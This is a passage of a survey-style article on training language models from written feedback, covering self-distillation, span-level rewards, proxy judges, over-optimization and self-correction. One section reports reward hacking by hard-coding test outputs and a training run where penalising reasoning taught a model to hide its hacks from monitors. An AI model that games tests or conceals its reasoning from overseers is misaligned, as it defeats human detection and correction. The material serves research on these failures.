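The teacher's average reward is 0.65 and the student's is 0.405. SDPO's loss correctly moves probability away from the student's mediocre answer, but most of it goes to the bad answer, so the student's average reward falls by about 0.016. This happens because the loss scales each change by the student's current probability of giving that answer, and the student almost never gives the excellent one.

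Agrawal and colleagues replace the loss with the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\, \log p_\theta(v),$$

which weights each token by the teacher's probability. An idealised step then moves the student straight towards the teacher, and the average reward in the example rises by about 0.025. Jensen–Shannon divergence, SDPO's stabiliser, does not provide this guarantee.

They found a second weakness in how SDPO assigns credit. SDPO compares student and teacher at each token but ignores how an early choice leads to disagreement later. In a two-step example, the average reward stays at 1/3 with this approach but rises to 2/5 when the later disagreement is counted. Their method, DistIL, therefore adds a penalty to each token for the disagreement that follows it. DistIL adapts DAgger, an older form of imitation learning in which an expert gives advice on the situations the learner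 gets into.

On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2 percent of problems, compared with 46.7 for SDPO and 40.5 for GRPO. On the science questions, its average was about 3 points higher than SDPO's for both models. The proof shows that SDPO can fail, but these modest gains suggest that it usually doesn't fail that way.

### When the teacher knows too much

The most serious reports of failure come from mathematics. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 14,000 varied problems, with full solutions in the teacher's input. SDPO reduced its accuracy on AIME24 by about 40 percent, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0.

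They trace the loss to a drop in expressions of doubt such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". The model used about 183 of these words per answer and wrote 13,000 tokens when working unaided, but used 9 and wrote under 1,900 tokens when its input included the solution. A model given the solution doesn't need to hesitate or check its work. A student trained to imitate it also stops checking, even though it has to find the answer itself.

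Two further experiments support this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the solution in view, and its AIME24 score fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent. When they fine-tuned it on correct answers that it had written without seeing the solution, the score fell only to 51.0 percent. They then ran GRPO with an added penalty on words that express doubt. This also shortened answers and reduced accuracy, though less than SDPO did.

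The findings are compatible with SDPO's earlier successes. The chemistry questions came from only six types of problem, and the programming test reused its training problems, so the model could learn what to do without exploring. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, SDPO also learned quickly but did badly on new problems. They found that a slowly updated teacher gave worse results than a frozen one, because each more confident student became the next teacher.

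These experiments gave the teacher solutions, and removing the reasoning from those solutions reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Critiques may be safer because they reveal less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such failures, also attributes them to the kind of information the teacher receives rather than to self-distillation itself. It classes error feedback as partial information, which leaves more of the reasoning to the model.

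In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 282 mathematics problems, giving the teacher either step-by-step critiques or reference solutions. Accuracy reached 35.8 percent with critiques and 30.6 percent with solutions, compared with 19.7 percent for GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each measure on those same problems, so the 5-point lead of critiques over solutions could be chance.

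Their token-by-token analysis is more informative. A reference solution made the teacher disagree with almost every token, even in a correct answer, because the solution used different wording and steps. The critiques concentrated the disagreement just after the error, but only when the critic copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty one. If the critic only noted that a step was correct, the teacher's probabilities for that step fell. This seems at odds with the SDPO result that including the failed attempt hurt learning. The difference may be that these critiques copied the correct steps but not the error.

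Even a good critique may not be enough if the teacher only re-scores text. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) draws on evidence that finding an error can take reasoning. SDPO's teacher cannot reason before it assigns probabilities, so it may need a critique that has already located the error.

### Learning from users' follow-up messages

Users often criticise an answer by continuing the conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to these messages. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, yes or no, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With that message in its input, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, and training makes them less likely even without the message.

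The researchers used 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. They selected conversations with signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. The table shows the model's scores before and after training. The tests were AlpacaEval 2.0 with its length correction, IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and hard prompts from ArenaHard, mostly mathematics and coding.

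| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, but they are notable because older OpenAI models wrote the answers in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on those same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' reactions. With conversations chosen at random, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. Unrelated messages did little harm, because a new question such as "What is 27*4?" barely changes the model's predictions about the previous answer.

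The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model won more than 85 percent of comparisons with the original. One model both played the user and judged the answers, so real users might be harder to satisfy. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour this way, because the method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation.

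Honest comments can also train a model badly when it serves many people. If one user writes "Don't include n" and another asks for n to be included, the two critiques produce opposite teachers for the same prompt. The student has no information about which user it is answering. If one teacher gives `+ 1` a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the student's best compromise is 0.5, which amounts to guessing. More generally, *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that a student can never fully match a teacher whose predictions depend on information the student lacks. Late in training, trying to match such a teacher can make the student memorise links between particular prompts and solutions.

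Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to keep a model from overgeneralizing from such comments. Their method, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and sorts them by whether every valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy them. A factual correction must hold in every valid answer, so it is a "Fix". A request for a kitchen analogy is optional, so it is a "Spec". Unrelated, unclear or conflicting comments are "Null", and the model does not learn from them. "Don't include n" would be a Spec or a Null, depending on how one reads "from 1 to n", but not a Fix.

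Only the Fixes go through SDPO and change the model's default answers. A second set of added weights, trained on the Specs, takes the request and the default answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a change for the model to make. On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated users, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 without training, 49.6 with plain SDPO, 51.9 with Fixes alone and 55.9 with the full method. For the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, plain SDPO lowered the score from 49.8 to 48.7, while SLIFT raised it to 53.2.

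Ministral scored 51.1 when both the Fixes and the Specs were distilled into its default behaviour, no better than the 51.4 it scored without the Specs. Fixes made up less than a quarter of the comments, so most comments were unsuitable as general lessons. Li and colleagues found feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0 percent of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4 percent of tasks with real users.

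## Turning critiques into rewards

A developer can have a judge convert a critique into numbers for reinforcement learning, instead of having the model learn from the critique's text, as in self-distillation. "Don't include n" might become a score of 2 out of 10 for the whole function, or a −1 attached to `+ 1`. Either way, the model has to find the fix by trying other answers.

### A reward for each span

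*Text2Grad* assigns rewards to spans, the particular phrases that a critique praises or faults. Its training has three stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads a prompt and an answer, along with test results if the answer is code. It reasons about the answer's quality and writes a one-paragraph critique. It then quotes the phrases responsible for the strengths and weaknesses it described, with at most two phrases of each kind for summaries. Between 0.9 and 2.5 percent of the quoted phrases did not match the answer word for word, and the researchers removed them.

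In the second stage, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward model, learns to produce the same output, a critique followed by a list of good and poor spans. Because it writes the critique first, its choice of spans can depend on the critique.

The third stage trains the answering model, using a reward for each token:

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a good span,} \\ -1 & \text{if it is in a poor span,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

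The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO in which a second network predicts the reward still to come at each position. If those predictions are held constant and the KL penalty is left out, a token's advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\, \delta_k,$$

where T is the last position and γλ is a discount, typically about 0.95.

A token's advantage therefore includes the discounted rewards of everything after it. If the only reward in the Python example is −1 on the token `+ 1`, that token's advantage is −1, but `n`, just before it, gets −0.95, and `range`, five tokens before `+ 1`, gets −0.77. The second network is meant to cancel these undeserved penalties on average. SDPO's token-level advantages don't spread backwards like this, because each one compares two predictions at a single position.

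The paper calculates that a reward given 20 tokens before the end counts about 2.8 times as much as the same reward given at the end, and describes this as nearly three times more effective. But the factor comes entirely from the discount and doesn't show whether the labels are right. A more important benefit is that the closing brackets after `+ 1` aren't penalized for it.

This scheme handles omissions poorly, as CUT does. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry that the manuscript may be rejected. GPT-4o marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor spans, because its instructions allow it to mark a phrase as poor if something more important could have replaced it. The reward therefore penalizes words that are present without identifying the missing worry.

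### What span rewards gained

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, Python problems and general questions. The summary score is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. The code score is the percentage of problems solved on the first try, averaged across four tests.

| Training method | Summaries | Code | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
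| Before this training | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 | 6.87 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 | 7.01 |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 | 7.08 |
| PPO, one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 | 7.43 |
| Text2Grad, spans labelled without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 | 7.49 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad came first on every measure, though some of the leads are small. On HumanEval, one of the four code tests, it beat PPO by 3.1 points, or about five of the 164 problems. The ROUGE-L scores for summaries also need careful reading, because the metric evidently favours models that have learned the style of the references. GPT-4o, which was not trained on this dataset, scored only 0.203. A GPT-4 judge also preferred Text2Grad's summaries, with a win-rate gain of 12 percent over PPO.

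The fifth row shows that the critique's words matter even though the answering model never reads them. When GPT-4o labelled the spans directly, without first reasoning or writing an explanation, the code score fell below that of the untrained model. This is probably because writing an explanation leads to better labels. On code, 84 percent of the tokens that the full reward model marked as poor agreed with GPT-4o's labels, compared with 75 percent without the explanations.

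Labelling more tokens did not help. In the full method, about 30 percent of the tokens in a summary carried a reward. When the researchers had about 70 percent labelled, many of the labels fell on function words and the summary score dropped to 0.196, its level before reinforcement learning. Giving extra weight to nouns and verbs, or to the start of each span, also did worse than treating all tokens in a span equally. Replacing GPT-4o's critiques with human ones gave a score of 0.286, almost the same as the full method, so the approach does not seem to depend on a model's way of writing critiques.

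The reward model is much less reliable on general questions than on code. On general questions, GPT-4o had marked only 46 percent of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found only 22 percent of GPT-4o's poor tokens. Human annotators nevertheless accepted 82 percent of the annotations they checked. Low agreement with GPT-4o can coexist with high human acceptance because a long answer contains many phrases that a critic could reasonably quote. But if the reward model misses most faults, the answering model can commit them without penalty, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit such gaps.

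### An expert's critiques and a weaker judge

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how soon a model exploits the gaps in its judge and whether fresh critiques can close them. They were interested in work that only an expert can assess, where the expert has time to read only a small share of what the model writes.

Their solution is a proxy reward model, a weaker judge that learns from the expert's critiques and scores the remaining answers. The answering model trains against the proxy until it over-optimizes and the expert's scores for its answers start to fall. The expert then critiques some of the model's current answers, the proxy learns from those critiques, and training resumes.

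They tried this on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique, discussed what score the work deserved, and then gave one out of 100. In both cases the proxy started as a copy of the answering model.

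To set an upper limit, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They report each method's result as a share of that gain:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with proxy} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with direct expert training} - \text{starting score}}.$$

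Recovering 80 percent of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points.

| How the proxy learns from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics added to its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger datasets | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |
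| Fine-tuning, smaller datasets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The first row shows the best score before over-optimization, which the researchers found by checking with the expert every 50 to 100 steps. Haiku could already judge research plans fairly well without help. Another baseline used the critiques to rewrite the answering model's instructions without changing its weights. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25 percent of it for plans.

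### Rubrics and their limits

Changing the proxy's instructions takes fewer resources than the other way of updating it. A strong model compared the expert's assessments of ten answers with the proxy's and wrote a rubric, a detailed guide to awarding points. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and averaged several gradings of each story.

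The first rubric helped with stories, but later ones added little. After the model trained against a rubric, its new stories scored close to the maximum, and rewording the rubric further did little to restore the proxy's ability to tell them apart. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the proxy's original instructions. Haiku may already have learned most of what a rubric could include.

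Showing the proxy complete examples of the expert's grading generally worked worse than using rubrics, because over-optimization began sooner. The exception was giving each story topic its own examples, which also recovered about 35 percent of the gap. The same approach did not improve results on research plans.

In the rubric experiments, the expert spent most of their effort choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimization, and little on the critiques that informed the rubrics. A developer with only ten critiques would still need hundreds of expert judgments to know when to stop optimizing. Critiquing the answers on which the proxy was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than critiquing randomly chosen answers, so it did not reduce the expert's effort.

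### Fine-tuning on feedback and on scores

Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better. In the main version, the proxy learned to reproduce the expert's whole written assessment, ending with the score. This required a lot of initial data, because training Qwen3-8B on a small number of assessments made it agree with the expert less than before. Even the smallest setting began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update.

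Ye and Benton also tested whether the proxy needed the expert's scores. They showed it only the expert's critique, not the score, and had it write its own assessment, including a score. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the proxy to write the rest without seeing the critique. This is close to self-distillation, but it trains the judge instead of the answering model. On stories, the method recovered about 80 percent of the gap, as much as training on full assessments with the same amount of data. The result is useful because people often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to choose between a 62 and a 67. Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied between gradings, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

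Training the proxy on scores without critiques worked much worse. The researchers gave it an extra output that predicted the expert's score directly and trained it on as many stories as in the largest fine-tuning run, but over-optimization set in within 200 steps after every update. The proxy trained on full assessments went 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gap.

This is some of the best evidence that critiques make a better reward than scores do, but the comparison changes two things at once. The score-only proxy neither learned from critiques nor wrote one before scoring. It had to judge a 1,000-word story in a single step, while the other proxy could first go through the plot and the prose. Some of the benefit may come from that extra reasoning. To separate the two, researchers could have a proxy write its own assessments and reward it only for matching the expert's scores.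 If it lasted as long as the proxy trained on critiques, the expert's critiques would not explain the benefit.

The Text2Grad ablation without reasoning is similarly ambiguous, because it removed both the explanations and the reasoning that produced them. In both studies, a judge that wrote before it scored gave better results, but neither study shows how much of the improvement depends on the content of what the judge wrote.

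### Predicting when a proxy will fail

Before training, a developer can estimate a proxy's usefulness from how well its preferences match the expert's. Reinforcement learning of the GRPO kind compares answers to the same prompt, so it makes no difference if the proxy is more generous than the expert overall. Write $A_{\text{pr}}$ for an answer's advantage under the proxy and $R_{\text{exp}}$ for the expert's score. Under simplifying assumptions, a small training step of size η changes the expert's average score by

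$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}\, A_{\text{pr}}\big].$$

Suppose the expert gives four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy gives them 80, 75, 60 and 65. The proxy's scores are 15 points higher on average and put the last two stories in the wrong order. Its advantages are 10, 5, −10 and −5. The average product of these and the expert's advantages is 75, so training against this proxy should still raise the expert's score. The correlation between the two sets of advantages is about 0.85.

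Ye and Benton found that this correlation helps in choosing between proxies of the same kind, though measuring it well takes about 1,000 expert samples. It is a poor predictor of decline, because the formula overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because quality can collapse suddenly when stories become incoherent or far too long. The formula predicts only one small step ahead, and the correlation itself falls as the model moves towards answers that the proxy overrates.

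This explains why the critiques have to be fresh. The researchers took the proxies from successive updates and trained a new copy of Qwen3-8B against each one. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories, but after several hundred training steps, the later proxies agreed better. Those from the second and third rounds closed the whole gap without further updates, while the first, which was based only on the untrained model's stories, did not. The later critiques had given the proxy information about faults that appear only when a model is trained to score well on it.

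### What a recovered gap means

In all these experiments, a language model acted as the expert and also scored the results. Recovering 100 percent of the gap therefore means getting scores from Claude Opus as high as those achieved by training on its scores directly. It does not show that people would enjoy the stories or that the research plans would work.

The upper limit is somewhat arbitrary because Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop training directly on the expert's scores. With further training, the model collapsed into producing similar answers, so the expert was evidently open to over-optimization too. A human expert might be harder to exploit or less consistent, and either would change the figures.

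The study covers two tasks and two pairs of models, with only one or two runs of each method. The researchers report that results varied much less between runs of the same method than between methods, so the large differences between methods are probably real. The comparisons with critiques alone and with scores alone are less certain because they were made only with Qwen3-8B on stories.

The savings are also relative to a very high starting point. If a human expert took half an hour to critique a research plan, the 3,000 critiques needed at the start of the smallest setting would take 1,500 hours. A large developer could manage that, but a single specialist could not. Rubrics need fewer samples but recovered much less.

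### A model that judges its own answers

A developer can also do without the expert and let the model judge its own answers. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI did this for open-ended tasks when it trained its Kimi K2 model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics describe general values such as clarity. Others target known tricks, for instance by forbidding answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good. People write further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

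A critic that shares the answering model's weights might share its blind spots, and it has no expert to correct it. To address this, Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, while the answering model improves. The company argues that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgments. That is plausible when an answer's faults are errors of fact or logic, but there is less reason to expect practice at checking code to improve judgments about tone. Moonshot notes that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. This would reward a style of writing, much as Constitutional AI's preference model came to reward stock reassurance.

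The report on its successor, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes judges of this kind for coding and search agents as well as chat. Training uses several alternative rubrics so that the model can't adapt to just one. This reduces the reward for exploiting any single loophole, but it doesn't help with a fault that none of the rubrics cover.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the judge reads that reasoning as well as the answer, a penalty intended for bad behaviour can be applied to the description of the behaviour instead.

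Google reported an accidental case of this in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain that a penalty for reward hacking had been applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that only handles the tests. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and concern a small training run that did not contribute to any production model.

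During that run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

The 61 percent refers to words, so it overstates how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. The share of hacks that it mentioned fell from 88.8 to 63.6 percent. If hacks became 26 percent more common overall, as their typical features did, the number of mentioned hacks fell by only about 10 percent, while the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

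Suppose a model makes two attempts at a programming task, and both hard-code the expected outputs. The first states this plan in its reasoning, and the second doesn't. A judge that reads the reasoning catches only the first attempt, so it gives the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. GRPO then assigns the first a negative advantage and the second a positive one, which trains the model towards hard-coding outputs without saying so. A judge that sees only the code gives both attempts the same reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its plan.

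Google compared the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the judge. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the fall in the first. Two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge makes hacks harder to catch, because they are often easiest to spot in the reasoning. In the example, a judge that sees only the code may miss both hacks and reward them. Developers can still read the reasoning to detect hacking, then repair the tests or teach the judge to recognise hard-coded answers. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

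Rewards based on critiques need particular care when the critic reads the model's reasoning, because it is likely to quote the most incriminating sentence. If Text2Grad's reward model also read the reasoning, it might assign −1 to the sentence disclosing the shortcut and 0 to the hard-coded outputs. The penalty would then train the model to stop disclosing the shortcut. Restricting the quoted spans to the final answer would put the penalty on the code, provided the critic could detect the hack there.

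## When models can find and fix their own errors

Self-critique only helps if a model can notice that something is wrong with its own answer, locate the mistake and repair it. It can fail at any one of these steps. In the small-model tests of Constitutional AI, Gemma and Qwen often missed the harm in their own answers, while Llama often identified it but didn't remove it.

Moderate failure rates at each step of self-correction compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a model notices 80 percent of its wrong answers, locates the mistake in 60 percent of those, and repairs 70 percent of the mistakes it locates. It then corrects only about 34 percent of its wrong answers. It may also find fault with correct answers and replace them with wrong ones.

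### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned self-critique into a general procedure that needs no training. A model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, up to four times. The prompts contain worked examples of comments that point to a particular phrase and propose a particular change. Each rewrite can draw on all the earlier drafts and comments:

$$y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, j_0, \dots, y_t, j_t).$$

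In one example, the model has written a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N. It comments that the loop is slow and a formula would be better, then revises the code to return `(n*(n+1))//2`.

The table gives GPT-4's scores. Some are automatic measures, and others are the share of comparisons that each version won.

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
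| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing that must include given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The paper's average gain of about 20 points mixes these measures. In dialogue, the two scores add up to 100, so the 49-point difference means the revision won about three in four comparisons.

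The content of the comments mattered more for some tasks than others. ChatGPT scored 43.2 on sentiment reversal with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. On making code faster, its corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

The models hardly improved at mathematics because they rarely noticed their mistakes. ChatGPT said everything looked good on 94 percent of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

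### Gains that came from the test

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that self-correction made reasoning worse when the model had no outside information. They had models answer a question, review the answer and try again, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, which is called oracle stopping. The table compares results with and without oracle stopping on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

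| Model and test | First answer | With oracle stopping | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Oracle stopping keeps every correct answer, so accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options would fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and half after two rounds. Starting from 75.8 percent, it would reach 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent GPT-3.5 reached with oracle stopping.

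Self-correction can also raise scores because the first prompt was weak. Madaan and colleagues asked a model to write text using given concepts. They did not clearly tell it to use all of them in the first prompt, but in the feedback prompt they asked which were missing. Their method, Self-Refine, raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0 to 67.0 percent. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, coverage was 81.8 percent before any refinement. Applying Self-Refine to those answers lowered it to 75.1 percent.

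In the same study, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K after nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent. Any method that calls the model several times needs to beat a majority vote over the same number of responses.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found these flaws in many of the positive results. They concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that models can correct their own errors on general tasks when prompted to give themselves feedback. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter. It also worked after fine-tuning on a large amount of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

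Self-correction also worked on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four given numbers, anyone can check a solution with simple arithmetic.

These criticisms apply less directly to training, because developers often have known answers or tests for mathematics and code that users lack. When Chen and colleagues trained CodeGen on revisions, they kept only programs that passed the tests, so a revision that failed wasted computing time but never became a training example.

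Kamoi and colleagues include Constitutional AI among the studies with a weak first prompt, because the model was not told to avoid harm in its first answer. This is a fair objection to calling the result self-correction. But in Anthropic's later work on teaching Claude its constitution, rewriting helped even though the model had the relevant section when it wrote the first answer. Rewriting can therefore improve an answer even when the first prompt is good, at least for questions of values.

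### When a second look lowers accuracy

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. If the critique step repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, the new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)r.$$

Accuracy rises only when

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The table shows the largest share of right answers a model can get wrong on revision without lowering its overall accuracy, if it corrects 30 percent of its wrong answers.

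| First-answer accuracy | Spoil rate that cancels the repairs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

A model that is usually right can lose accuracy by spoiling a small share of its right answers. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K questions, one round of self-correction reduced its right answers from 191 to 183. It had only nine wrong answers to repair. If it repaired none of them, it spoiled eight right answers, or 4 percent. If it repaired all nine, it spoiled 17, or 9 percent, which is more than any repair rate could have offset.

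The same formula gives the share of correct examples in a training set made from unchecked revisions. A developer who lets a 95-percent-accurate model revise its answers may add errors to the data. If tests or an answer key can filter the revisions, the spoil rate no longer matters, and even a low repair rate adds useful examples.

### Locating and repairing a mistake

Models' early failures to correct their own reasoning seem to have come more from trouble finding mistakes than from trouble fixing them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in objective and unambiguous cases. The models did better on all five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had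 trouble locating a mistake in a student's solution even with a correct solution to compare it with.

Giving a model its own guess about where an error is can make it correct fewer errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to correct their wrong answers to school mathematics problems, with and without a hint that gave the model's own guess about which step was wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 percent of its wrong answers without a hint and 15.5 percent with one. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 29.1 and 12.8 percent. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 wrong answers without a hint and 8 with one.

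Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29 percent of them. A model can solve a problem again and get it right without noticing its first mistake, so multiplying the success rates of the three steps gives only a rough estimate of how often it corrects itself.

Li also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct than arithmetic slips. If so, the repair rate would fall as the required ratio of repairs to spoiled answers rises. The idea is plausible, but DeepSeek's repair rate was measured on 30 errors, and its confidence interval of 6 to 35 percent includes the rates of both weaker models. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment did not measure how often the models spoil correct ones.

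### Reasoning models check themselves, mostly to agree

The models in the 2023 dispute gave an answer and reviewed it only when asked. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write a long chain of thought and often check or redo their work in it before giving their first answer.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked every place where a chain reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94 percent of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

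More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than hard ones.

These gains are small, but the models made them without outside information, so the claim that self-correction lowers accuracy doesn't hold for these reasoning models in mathematics. The models rarely change their answers, which helps by limiting how many correct ones they can make wrong.

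Kang and colleagues may also have missed the most useful corrections. If a model corrects a mistake in a calculation before reaching any answer, their method counts the correction as part of the first attempt. *FoE* (2026) examines errors within each attempt and finds that true corrections made up 67.1 percent of correction behaviour in the first solution. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct became more common than true ones. Overall, reflection fixed only a very small part of the errors.

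The checks a model makes after finishing an answer can be especially shallow. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. The researchers then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or another reasoning model, QwQ, had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after the wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This helped, so the models had some ability to correct themselves that they had not been using. However, the test included only wrong answers, and the same prompt might have led the models to abandon right ones.

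Text that contains reflection can still be good training data, even if it barely improves a model's ability to check itself. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on correct chains of thought, cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Every dataset had 28 million tokens. Models trained with the sixth cut-off were about 4 points more accurate than those trained with the first, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better reflection. The researchers suspect that first answers improved because repeated checks show the model several ways to solve the same problem.

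### Training a model to correct itself

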